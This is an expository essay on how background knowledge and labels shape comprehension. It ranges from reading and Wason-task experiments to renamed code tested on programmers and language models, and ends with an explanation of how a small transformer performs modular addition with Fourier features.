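InThinking's *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* describes the procedure. Everyone heard the recording once, at the same time, but their answer booklets differed. One group never learned the topic, another learned it after the recording, and the third learned it beforehand. They rated their comprehension from 1 to 7 and had five minutes to write down what they remembered. Two judges compared their answers with a list of 18 ideas from the passage. The Teaching Professor's *Having Knowledge Is Not the Same as Using It* gives the average scores as percentages of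 the maximum:

| When listeners learned the topic | Number of people | Comprehension rating | Ideas recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 | 33% | 16% |
| After the passage | 17 | 30% | 15% |
| Before the passage | 18 | 64% | 32% |

People who knew the topic beforehand recalled about six of the 18 ideas. Everyone else recalled about three, and learning the topic afterwards did not help.

This is surprising, because by the time they wrote down their answers, people who learned the topic late had the same information as those who learned it early. Both groups had heard the passage and knew its topic, and presumably both knew how to wash clothes. They probably differed because listeners have to interpret each sentence as they hear it. Someone already thinking of laundry immediately connects "facilities" with a washing machine, while someone who doesn't know the topic hears only a series of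 vague remarks. People forget exact wording quickly, so by the time these listeners learn the topic, they remember little of the passage to apply it to. Bransford and Johnson concluded that knowledge helps comprehension only if it is already active in the listener's mind.

The late group's results also rule out the possibility that people who know the topic remember no more of the passage and only guess what a text about laundry would contain, because the late group could have made the same guesses.

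Bransford and Johnson wrote the passage to be as vague as possible, whereas a normal text about laundry would mention clothes in the first line. So they showed that a missing topic can ruin comprehension, but not that it often does. They also measured only how well people felt they had understood the passage and how much they remembered. They did not test understanding with questions such as what might go wrong if someone did too much at once.

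Most importantly, the listeners could not go back over the passage. If they had had it on paper, people who learned the topic late could have reread it and would probably have caught up. That favours the weaker claim that knowledge changes only the effort of understanding. But people who never learned the topic would still have had to think of laundry for themselves, much as a number scrabble player has to think of drawing the square. The passage gave them little more than a structure (sort, do something, sort again, put away, repeat) that fits washing dishes nearly as well.

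### Readers who know baseball and readers who don't

Bransford and Johnson's listeners needed a reminder of something they already knew, but some readers lack the knowledge itself. Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, compared the importance of prior knowledge and reading skill. They gave all 624 seventh- and eighth-graders at an American school a baseball knowledge test, which teachers read aloud so that poor readers would not be at a disadvantage. They then chose 64 of these pupils, 16 for each combination of good or poor reading and high or low knowledge of the game.

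Each pupil silently read a 625-word account of half an inning between the Milwaukee Brewers and the Detroit Tigers. The account had five parts, and after each one the pupil acted out the play with wooden figures on a model field and then described it aloud. Next came a conversation about school, to clear the pupil's short-term memory, and finally a summary of the whole account. These are the average scores:

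| Pupils | Correct moves (of 40) | Statements retold (of 197) | Statements in summary (of 197) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers, high knowledge | 31.4 | 131.5 | 35.3 |
| Poor readers, high knowledge | 27.5 | 113.8 | 30.4 |
| Good readers, low knowledge | 18.8 | 68.4 | 14.5 |
| Poor readers, low knowledge | 13.9 | 48.4 | 12.8 |

Poor readers who knew baseball did far better than good readers who did not. Still, good readers outscored poor readers with similar knowledge in all three columns. Recht and Leslie found no significant effect of reading skill when they tested all their measures together, and they concluded that good readers without the knowledge were no better off than poor ones. That conclusion is too strong, because the gaps between good and poor readers in the moves and the retelling are large enough that separate tests of those two measures would have found them significant.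 But on both measures, knowledge made about three times as much difference as reading skill.

Recht and Leslie chose pupils with adequate vocabulary, including the poor readers, and let them ask about anything unfamiliar, so the results do not apply to children who struggle with the words themselves. Pupils who had learned a lot about baseball probably also liked it, and may have read more carefully for that reason.

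Still, knowledge would help a reader infer what a text leaves out. Suppose that, in an account of a baseball game, a batter hits into a double play with one out and a runner on first base. A double play puts two players out, and three outs end a team's turn to bat. Unless the text mentions that the other team bats next, a reader needs to know these rules to work it out, and spending longer on the text won't help a reader who doesn't know them.

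So the stronger claim, that knowledge changes what a reader understands, is true of this reader. But someone who thinks understanding depends only on structure can accept this case, because the reader lacks a fact that a teacher could supply in a sentence. The washing passage is harder to explain this way, since the late group had every fact the early group had.

On some topics, readers may need a certain amount of knowledge before knowing more helps them much. In *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?* (2019), Tenaha O'Reilly, Zuowei Wang and John Sabatini tested 3,534 American high-school students on what they knew about ecology and then on how well they understood several texts about it. They found a point at which the relationship between the two scores changed. Students who knew more understood only slightly more below that point, where the slope was 0.18, but much more above it, where the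 slope was 0.81.

The Association for Psychological Science's *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension* reports a threshold of about 59% correct on the knowledge test. In one part of the test, students decided which of 44 words were related to ecosystems. Basic words such as "habitat" and "species" better predicted which side of the threshold a student would be on than "bioremediation" or "fauna" did.

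The threshold may be less sharp than it looks. Someone guessing would get about half of the word list right, so differences among low scores are partly luck. Luck on one test doesn't predict success on another, and that alone would make the slope shallower at low scores. O'Reilly and his colleagues also didn't teach anyone about ecology, so they couldn't check whether students who crossed the threshold would understand more.

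### One language in two alphabets

Sometimes the missing knowledge is only a set of letters. Larkin and Simon call the Roman, Cyrillic and Greek alphabets "nearly isomorphic", and for Serbian the match between Roman and Cyrillic is almost perfect. Here is the word for a restaurant in both:

```
Roman       r e s t o r a n
Cyrillic    р е с т о р а н
```

Someone who speaks the language but reads only Roman letters sees a Cyrillic word as something like "pectopah". With a table of the 30 Cyrillic letters, they could slowly read a newspaper and understand all of it, because they already know the words and what they refer to. The unfamiliar alphabet affects only how much effort reading takes, as the weaker claim predicts.

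Serbs who learned both alphabets at school can read either one easily. This undermines Larkin and Simon's newspaper example but fits their theory. They expected training to remove the difficulty, but only after readers had learned and practised a whole new set of rules for recognising words, as Serbian children do in primary school.

### Four cards

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason invented a puzzle that seems to need no special knowledge. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are:

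```
 A     K     4     7
```

The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which of these four cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true of them?

The answer is A and 7. Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, and the A could have an odd number behind it, while the 7 could have a vowel. The K is irrelevant because the rule does not restrict consonants, and the 4 is irrelevant because either kind of letter may go with an even number.

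Very few people give the correct answer, A and 7. *Semantics as a Foundation for Psychology* (Stenning and van Lambalgen, 2001) cites results from 1970 in which 4% of participants chose it, while 46% chose A and 4 and 33% chose only A.

Richard Griggs and James Cox tried a different rule in 1982. They asked people to imagine that they were police officers looking for under-age drinkers in a bar. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age. Each card stands for one customer, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. With suitable cards, the two puzzles match:

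| Letters and numbers | Customers | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Drinking beer | Yes, because the other side could break the rule |
| K | Drinking cola | No, because the rule does not restrict this customer |
| 4 | Aged 22 | No, because this customer may drink anything |
| 7 | Aged 16 | Yes, because the other side could break the rule |

According to Nautilus, 75% of participants solved the drinking version.

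An early explanation was that people remember cases of under-age drinking and so know what to look for. Another study by the same pair suggests that memory is at most part of the answer. InThinking's *Cox and Griggs (1982)* reports that the pair gave 144 Florida students three rules each. Only five solved a version with letters and numbers, while 87 solved the drinking version. But 62 solved a version in which people wearing blue had to be over 19, and nobody can have remembered a case of that. However, some students saw the blue rule immediately after the drinking rule, which may have helped them.

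Local knowledge does seem to matter in other cases. In 1972, when Britain charged less for unsealed mail, Philip Johnson-Laird, Paolo Legrenzi and Maria Legrenzi found that British participants did well with a rule about the stamps required on sealed envelopes. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* reports that Griggs and Cox could not reproduce the result when they gave the same rule to Americans, who had no experience of such a regulation.

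Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak suggested an explanation that fits both findings. People learn general patterns for permissions and obligations, such as "to do this, you must first meet that condition", and can apply them to an unfamiliar rule about blue clothes if they recognise it as a regulation. Americans may not have seen any point in the rule about envelopes, and so may not have treated it as a regulation.

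### Whether the two rules have the same form

Several psychologists concluded from these results that logic has little to do with how people reason. They argued that because the two rules have the same form, people who solve one and fail the other can't be reasoning by form.

Ken Manktelow and David Over, and later Stenning and van Lambalgen, pointed out an important difference between the rules. The vowel rule describes the cards, and is either true or false. The drinking rule prescribes what customers may do, and people can obey it or break it. Logicians write the difference like this, where O means "it ought to be the case that":

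```
vowel → even number
O(beer → over the legal age)
```

A single vowel with an odd number behind it makes the vowel rule false. A 16-year-old with a beer breaks the drinking rule, but the rule would remain in force even if every customer in the bar did the same.

If someone testing the vowel rule turns over the A and finds an odd number, the rule is false and they don't need to turn over the 7. If they find an even number, they do. Whether the 7 is necessary depends on what is behind the A, and the instructions forbid turning over unnecessary cards. Wason wanted people to choose all their cards in advance, but Stenning and van Lambalgen report that some are inclined to answer that it depends on what they find, a reply the usual answer sheet has no place for. The problem does not arise in the bar, because whether one customer is breaking the law has nothing to do with the others, so a police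 officer has to check both suspects whatever the first check shows.

Some of the mistakes may also arise because everyday statements with "if" tolerate exceptions, but this can't explain most of them. A power cut doesn't make "If you press the switch, the light comes on" false, and someone who took the vowel rule in this way might think that no single card could refute it. Yet when psychologists show people a card with a 7 on one side and an A on the other, almost everyone agrees that it makes the rule false.

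The best evidence for the objection comes from an experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer, who co-wrote the mammogram study, and Klaus Hug. They used the same rule, that hikers who stay overnight must bring fuel, with the same wording in two tasks. People did fairly well when they had to enforce the rule, but much worse when they had to find out whether hikers or their guides usually brought the fuel. The tasks differed in whether people were looking for offenders or trying to find out what was true.

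A vowel with an odd number breaks the rule in the letter puzzle, just as beer with an underage customer does in the bar puzzle. But the solver is trying to establish something different in each, so the puzzles are isomorphic only if that goal isn't counted as part of their structure. Comparing 4% with 75% therefore cannot isolate the effect of the reader's knowledge.

One reply to the objection is that some descriptive rules are also easy:

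- Wason and David Green used a rule about the colours and lengths of pieces of wool in a factory, and people did just as well with it as with a rule about drinking.
- Dan Sperber and colleagues asked people to imagine an engineer checking whether a machine was printing cards correctly, and got good results in some versions.
- Amit Almor and Steven Sloman got good results with rules resembling simple laws of physics.

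These experiments are evidence against the psychologist Leda Cosmides's view that only rules about social exchange make the task easy, because evolution equipped people to detect cheats. They are weaker evidence against Stenning and van Lambalgen's position, because a production standard prescribes what the wool should be like, and a factory inspector looks for faulty pieces much as a police officer looks for offenders. Wason and Green also showed people only two cards instead of the usual four, which makes the puzzle easier. The rules about physics are the strongest counterexample, because physical laws cannot be broken and so there is no offender to look for.

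A better reply is that recognising the form of a rule itself takes knowledge. "Guests leave their shoes at the door" may describe what guests do or tell them what to do. The grammar is the same either way, so a visitor has to know something about the household to decide which is meant. Stenning and van Lambalgen agree that readers have to work out the form from context, and they consider this a large part of the task. Their objection therefore leaves background knowledge an important role in helping people decide what structure a sentence has before they reason with it.

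There is no agreement on why the letter version is so hard. The supplement to *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* summarises 16 theories, with bases including the meaning of "if", probability and neural models. It is also unclear how easily people can learn to solve it. InThinking reports that Wason tried to train people in 1968 and they kept making the same mistakes. But Language Log's *The Wason selection test* cites a 1971 experiment in which Wason and Diana Shapiro improved people's performance with systematic training. If training works, the letter version's disadvantage is not permanent, but more time to think alone does not seem to remove it.

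### Understanding as translation

It is hard to say whether someone who chooses A and 4 understands the vowel rule. They can tell whether a card breaks the rule when they see both sides, but they can't tell from one side whether they need to see the other. *Understanding is translation*, a 2018 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that such questions are badly put, and that one should ask whether a person can translate between one particular thing and another rather than whether they understand something.

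The post's main example is a loop in a computer program, which repeats an instruction for as long as some condition holds:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
```

Most programmers can translate this into a history of what happens. If *n* is 3, for instance, *i* goes from 0 to 1, then 2, then 3, and the loop stops. Fewer could immediately translate it into the kind of instructions that a processor follows:

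```
1. Set i to 0.
2. If i is not less than n, go to 5.
3. Add 1 to i.
4. Go to 2.
5. Continue with the rest of the program.
```

This version needs two jumps, one conditional (line 2) and one unconditional (line 4). A programmer who has never noticed this might feel they had not really understood loops. According to the post, they understood loops well in terms of what happens when the program runs, but less well in terms of machine instructions. Similarly, a self-taught singer may be able to repeat any tune they hear without being able to write it down.

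Understanding cannot consist entirely of translation. The post itself mentions a bilingual person who can translate a Japanese sentence containing the word for "integral" into English without knowing what an integral is. To understand the sentence, this person needs a translation into something they already understand, such as the area under a curve. But understanding areas also needs explaining, and if the answer is always another translation, the explanation never ends. It has to end with things a person can simply do, such as measuring a floor, counting apples or washing clothes. The ability account of understanding covers these abilities and can treat translation as another useful one.

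Still, the proposal is right that "she understands the rule" is incomplete until someone says what she can turn the rule into. It also fits the experiments in this section. The words "washing clothes" let listeners translate each vague sentence into something familiar, but only while they still remembered the sentence. A table of Cyrillic letters helps someone who already speaks Serbian but is almost useless to someone who doesn't. Pupils who didn't know baseball could read every word of the story but had no knowledge of the game to connect it with.

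The post also advises teachers to find something students already understand and drill them in translating both ways between it and the new material. Medical students who learn to convert percentages into counts are practising one direction. Students need to practise the other direction too, because a pupil who can shade the correct part of a number line for *x* > 5 may still be unable to write down the inequality from a line that is already shaded.

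## A causal diagram and a program with their names removed

Readers needed only the topic, "washing clothes", to make sense of Bransford and Johnson's vague passage. The labels on a scientific model may help readers understand it in the same way, and one can test this by replacing the labels with random strings and changing nothing else.

The diagram on the left is typical of the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematics of cause and effect. Each line is an arrow pointing down from a cause to its effect. Rain is more common in spring, and people use the sprinkler more in summer. Either rain or the sprinkler makes the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram on the right has the same arrows.

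```
          season                       K7Q
         /      \                     /   \
   sprinkler    rain               B2X     M9D
         \      /                     \   /
       wet pavement                    T4W
            |                           |
         slippery                      R1F
```

With probabilities added, such a diagram becomes a Bayesian network, or Bayes net. The probability of any combination of circumstances is then

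P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

where the bar means "given". Suppose that in a certain season it rains on 20% of days and the sprinkler runs on 40%, independently of the rain, and that nothing else wets the pavement. The pavement is then wet on 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 52% of days. Someone who sees that it is wet should raise the chance of rain from 20% to 20/52, or 38%. If they then see that the sprinkler is on, the chance falls back to 20%, because the sprinkler already explains the water.

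The calculation does not use the names. Learning that T4W is true raises the chance of M9D from 20% to 38%, and learning that B2X is also true lowers it back to 20%. Yet only the diagram on the left looks obvious, because the labels on the right could stand for anything.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth used this example in a 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. Wentworth argues that labels supply most of the apparent clarity of logical and causal models, which many people think are easy to interpret, unlike neural networks. A program that uses the model behaves the same way whatever the labels are. The same arrows could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. For Wentworth, interpreting a system means connecting its internal parts to things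 in the world, for example by finding a part of a neural network that responds to trees. Someone interpreting a causal model without its labels would have to do the same for each variable, and Wentworth sees no reason to think this would be easier than doing it for a neural network.

### An older complaint about names

The worry goes back at least to Drew McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). AI programs of that time often stored knowledge as links between symbols in the programming language Lisp. A program might represent the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott suggested replacing such names with automatically generated ones, such as G1073, to see whether the programmer still admired the system.

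Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* goes further and replaces the name of the link too, leaving G1071(G1072, G1073), which nobody could identify as being about happiness rather than hamburgers. McDermott made the same complaint about procedure names. According to *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he thought a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question", and should call it G0034 and then try to convince people that it understands something.

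McDermott's example is an extreme case, because a single link between two symbols has almost no structure. The causal diagram has more, so a reader can still understand some of it without the names. In the version on the right, the reader can tell that K7Q affects R1F only through T4W, and that changing R1F will affect nothing else. But the reader cannot tell whether B2X or M9D is the rain, because swapping them does not change the arrows.

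Removing the names also makes errors harder to find. Suppose somebody draws the arrow between rain and wet pavement the wrong way round. A reader who sees the names can spot the mistake, because wet pavement does not cause rain. If the variables are labelled M9D and T4W instead, either direction looks equally plausible. The named and unnamed diagrams have the same formal structure, but they are not informationally equivalent, because the names also record what the diagram is about.

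There is good reason to trust the labels on a small model that someone built by hand. Whoever built it presumably measured the rain with a gauge, and the variable remains connected to the gauge whatever anyone calls it, so removing the names might seem unfair. But this reasoning doesn't help with a large model learned from data if it contains intermediate variables that nobody measured or named.

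### Size and structure

Several people who commented on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* thought the title was overstated. One pointed out that if a probabilistic model solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, people will probably understand neither model. This commenter would have preferred a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

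Another commenter argued that structure matters as well as size. A system based on a large Bayes net reaches its answers by a known method, combining many local constraints, while a neural network may do almost any kind of calculation. If researchers discovered that a neural network was performing Bayesian inference on an enormous Bayes net, that would be great progress, even if they didn't know what the variables meant. People who use a Bayes net directly know from the start that the system is doing Bayesian inference. A reply partly accepted the point, but added that a Bayes net without its inference method is much like a neural network, since both are circuits in which each part depends on only a few others.

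A third objection is that what matters is whether a system was designed or trained. An engineer could choose a meaning for every unit in a small neural network and set the connections accordingly, and the result would be easy to interpret. A researcher in probabilistic programming gave examples of very large models that people can work with, including the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. Perhaps no single person understands any of them completely. But people wrote these programs and named their parts, so the examples don't show that anyone could understand a model of that size without the names.

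Wentworth is right that a label is not evidence that a part does what the label suggests, and that we can learn little about a learned model with a billion variables from a tidy diagram with five named ones. The commenters are also right that fewer parts and a known method make a model easier to understand, even without names. The two sides disagree mainly about whether these advantages would last in a causal model large enough to do what neural networks do, and nobody in the discussion had such a model to examine.

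### The same program with different names

Programs are easier to experiment on. A programmer can rename every variable in a program without changing what it does, and then ask people about it. Here is a short function in the language Python, adapted from an experiment by Cates, Yunik and Feitelson, in *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*:

```
def variance(values):
    n = len(values)
    mean = sum(values) / n
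    return sum((x - mean)**2 for x in values) / n
```

And here it is with new names:

```
def f(a):
    b = len(a)
    c = sum(a) / b
    return sum((d - c)**2 for d in a) / b
```

Given the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7, both versions count four numbers and find their average, 4. They then add the squared distances from that average, 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, and divide by four to get 5. A reader with pencil and paper can work this out from either version, so for this question the names affect only how much effort the reader needs, which fits the weaker claim.

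Someone who has studied statistics will also recognise the formula in the second version and know that it measures how spread out the numbers are. Other readers can calculate the 5 but not say what it is for, though the word "variance" would give them something to look up. So the names may change what these readers understand, but they do it by adding information, so the example only weakly supports the stronger claim.

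### Experiments with programmers

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, gave 50 computer science undergraduates 12 questions each. Every question showed a function of fewer than 15 lines, in Python or JavaScript, and asked what it would return for a given input. Students had 75 minutes, with paper and a pencil but no way of running the code. Each saw a function in only one of five versions. In some, the researchers had changed the names, and in others they had rearranged the code so that the order of its steps was hard to follow. These are the shares of correct answers:

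| Version | JavaScript | Python | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | 38% | 40% |
| Meaningless names | 21% | 53% | 39% |
| Misleading names | 26% | 50% | 38% |
| Rearranged steps | 26% | 43% | 34% |
| Meaningless names and rearranged steps | 16% | 48% | 31% |

Students took 140 seconds on average with the original versions and about a minute longer with any of the altered ones. Renaming made almost no difference to overall accuracy, but meaningless names halved the success rate in JavaScript and raised it in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names tempted students to guess, while meaningless ones made them trace each step. In one problem, for instance, students who saw the original names found the right words but forgot that the function would return them as a list.

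That explanation is plausible, but the improvement in Python, from 24 correct answers out of 64 to 31 out of 59, could easily be chance. The fall in JavaScript, from 29 out of 67 to 10 out of 47, is less likely to be chance. The researchers also used different software to alter the two languages, so the contrast may not come from the languages themselves. Knowing Python mattered about as much as any of the alterations. Students with no Python experience got 32% of the Python questions right, compared with 51% for those with up to a year.

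Even in the "original" versions, the researchers replaced each function's own name, the most useful one, with a neutral name. The task also depends heavily on patience. In one function, each new term is the sum of three earlier ones, and students had to continue until they reached 927. Only one of the 12 students who saw this function with its steps in the original order and either original or misleading names succeeded.

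Earlier experiments disagree on how much names matter. *From Obfuscation to Comprehension*, by Avidan and Feitelson, cites work by Mariano Ceccato and colleagues in which people took about twice as long with code whose names had been altered as with code that had confusing extra conditions that never affect the result. That suggests names matter more than the order of the steps, while the combined results from 2026 suggest the opposite.

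In 2021, Cates and colleagues showed 113 people six mathematical functions, all called "foo", and asked for a better name for each. One version of each function wrote the calculation as long expressions. Another split it into steps and gave the intermediate results names such as "tmp1", and a third used the same steps with meaningful names such as "mean". In most cases, the version had little effect on how many people named the function correctly. For the variance function, 65% named the first version correctly and 68% the third. For a function that sorts a list, the figures were 95% and 94%.

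The exception was a function that checks whether a triangle has a right angle, where correct answers rose from 31% to 73%. This was the hardest of the six functions, and splitting it into steps helped even before the steps had good names. People did worse on a function that checks whether two lines are parallel when its steps had meaningless names than when it had no separate steps. These results make sense if readers need names mainly when they do not recognise the calculation. Most programmers have seen a sorting method many times and recognise it from the structure of the code.

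Avidan and Feitelson's *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* reports larger effects in a small study. Nine professional developers tried to explain six functions from widely used Java libraries. For each function, some developers saw the original variable names from the start. The others began with single letters, and the researchers revealed the real names in two stages. For a function that reverses part of a list, developers with the original names took between 2.5 and 8 minutes, and the others took between 7 and 19. Names also made a clear difference for two other functions.

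The reversing function stops just before the position its user specifies as the end. The code shows this by subtracting 1, but everyone who first read it with single-letter names missed this until they saw the name "endIndexExclusive". One said afterwards that they had noticed the subtraction from the start but misinterpreted it. The code already contained the information, so in this case the name helped by directing attention to it.

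### Experiments with language models

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested four language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on two collections of programs. ClassEval contains programs that resemble ordinary software, with long descriptive names. LiveCodeBench contains programming contest solutions, which tend to use names of one or two letters.

Models first had to summarise what a program was for. Given a program for the game Minesweeper, GPT-4o identified the game and explained how a player wins. Once the names were gone, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. These are the average scores out of 100 for summaries of whole ClassEval programs and of LiveCodeBench functions, before and after renaming:

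| Model | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 → 59 | 73 → 70 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87 → 72 | 88 → 82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88 → 77 | 84 → 78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86 → 66 | 78 → 78 |

The fall on ClassEval is not surprising, because the names indicated what the programs were for and the remaining code may not. A person would also struggle to recognise Minesweeper in an unlabelled grid, though someone who plays it might notice the counting of neighbouring squares. Scores fall less on contest programs because their names gave little information. GPT-4o marked all the summaries, including its own, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

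The second task was to predict a program's output, as the students had to. Here a fall is surprising, since the output depends only on the structure of the program, and renaming doesn't change that. Le and colleagues tried several kinds of new name. Some were plain numbered labels such as "var1", some were long strings of nearly identical characters, and some suggested the wrong behaviour, such as "compute_max" for a function that adds. On 96 of the more complicated LiveCodeBench programs, the models' first answers were correct this often:

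| Model | Original | Numbered | Lookalike | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 76% | 69% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99% | 95% | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99% | 99% | 92% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80% | 65% | 56% | 76% |

Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names help a model recall answers it saw in training. To check, they changed the inputs so that the correct outputs changed too, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. With the original names, GPT-4o did this 13 times on LiveCodeBench and Llama 4 Maverick did it nine times. With misleading names, the counts fell to two and three. So both models were sometimes recalling answers instead of working them out.

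Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, yet its accuracy fell from 99% to 92% with lookalike names. Every model in the table scored lowest with these names, well below its score with false names. Lookalike names are hard to tell apart, as they would be for a person, so part of the fall probably comes from mixing up variables. Numbered labels avoid that problem and are the fairer test. With those, the fall ranged from less than one percentage point for DeepSeek V3 to 15 for Llama 4 Maverick. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the size of these effects may have changed.

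### When a name misleads

On two of the six Java functions, the developers did better without the original names. One of these functions replaces individual characters. Replacing "ho" with "jy" in "hello" changes *h* to *j* and *o* to *y*, which gives "jelly". An ordinary search-and-replace would look for "ho", find no match and leave "hello" unchanged. The function's inputs are named "searchChars" and "replaceChars", and two of the four developers who saw these names from the start concluded that it was an ordinary search-and-replace, while everyone who began with single-letter names got it right.

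The other function shortens a text by cutting out the middle. One of its variables holds a number but is called "targetSting", a misspelling of "targetString", which suggests a piece of text. Of the developers who saw the original names from the start, one gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer, while everyone who first saw letters in place of the names succeeded. Avidan and Feitelson took both functions from widely used code and did not choose them for their bad names.

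The students in the 2026 experiment showed a similar pattern. When names were misleading, correct answers took longer than wrong ones in both languages. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that students who answered quickly had trusted the names.

Even a well-chosen name can cause this trouble if the code beneath it is wrong. Suppose the second line of the variance function is `n = len(values) - 1`. The variable "mean" then no longer holds the mean, and for 1, 3, 5 and 7 the function returns about 9 instead of 5. A reader who knows what a mean is may skip the line that calculates it. A reader of the renamed version has to look at that line, but has no reason to think it is wrong, because the name *c* doesn't indicate that the value should be an average. So names can lead a reader to miss an error, but without them a reader may see exactly what the code does and not know that it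 is a mistake.

Wentworth worries about labels that nobody has checked. He suggests that people may be lucky that neural networks have overtaken causal models, because a network's parts have no labels to tempt anyone into thinking they already know what the parts mean. The temptation returns when researchers find features inside a network and give them English names.

The variable called "rain" could mislead people in the same way. If the rain gauge is too close to the sprinkler, the variable will record rain whenever the sprinkler runs. The label and every calculation will still look right. To find the mistake, someone has to run the sprinkler on a dry day and see whether "rain" changes.

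## A small neural network explained in several ways

Unlike the parts of a hand-built causal model, the parts of a trained neural network don't come with labels, so researchers have to find out what they do before naming them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm inside the network. One popular test case is a network that adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks do this with a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

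Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a network of this kind with a modulus of 113. Its inputs are two numbers from 0 to 112. For 100 and 50, the right answer is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but it failed on most of the others until it had gone through the training set about 10,000 times.

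The network is a small transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, about 226,000 of them, and it uses them as follows:

1. A table gives each input number a list of 128 values.
2. An attention layer mixes the lists for the two inputs into one, in proportions that can depend on the inputs.
3. Each of 512 neurons multiplies the values in the mixed list by its own weights and adds up the results. It outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.
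4. Further tables turn the 512 outputs into a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The highest score wins.

The list of weights is nearly 18 times as long as the complete addition table. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that having every weight of a network is not enough to understand it, because understanding requires a compact description. For example, three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that networks for complicated tasks have compact descriptions, but addition with a remainder is a simple task, so this network was a good place to look for one.

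### Adding by turning a dial

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds by rotation. This is easier to follow with a modulus of 7, where the numbers 0 to 6 can be pictured as equally spaced marks on a dial. To add 5 and 4, you start at 5 and turn the dial four more marks, past 0, to reach 2.

The network has no dial, but it can store positions on one. The mark for a number *n* has the coordinates cos(2π*n*/7) and sin(2π*n*/7), which are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. Two identities from school trigonometry then do the turning:

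cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 5 and 4 they give −0.22 and 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2. To turn this position into an answer, the network gives each candidate *c* the score cos(2π(9 − *c*)/7). The score is 1 at *c* = 2 and about 0.62 at *c* = 1 and *c* = 3.

That lead is small, and with a modulus of 113 it would almost vanish, because the nearest wrong answers would score above 0.998. The network therefore uses several dials at once. On a second dial each number is two marks further on than the one before, and on a third dial it is three marks further on. Here are the scores for 5 + 4:

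| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark per number | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Two marks per number | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Three marks per number | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Only the right answer matches all three dials. A dial's frequency is its number of marks per step. A modulus of 113 allows 56 different frequencies, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

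The evidence for this is good. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network did much worse. When they deleted everything except the five, its error fell by 70%. The fit is imperfect, since about 15% of the neurons do not closely follow a single frequency. But a reader of this explanation can predict the effect of a change, such as removing a dial. With only the 226,000 weights, the reader would have to make the change to find out.

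### The same numbers in other coordinates

The waves are hard to see in the weights. Each of the 128 columns in the network's first table is a list of 113 values, one per input number, with no obvious pattern. Nanda and colleagues found the pattern by rewriting these lists with the discrete Fourier transform, which describes a list as a sum of waves.

For a list of seven numbers, the transform gives seven other numbers: the average, and the amounts of cosine wave and sine wave at each of three frequencies. Take this list:

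1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62

The transform turns the list into 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, which means one unit of the slowest cosine wave and nothing else. Adding the waves back together recovers the original list, so both lists contain the same information. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls the transform a change of basis much like any other, meaning a description of the same thing in different coordinates.

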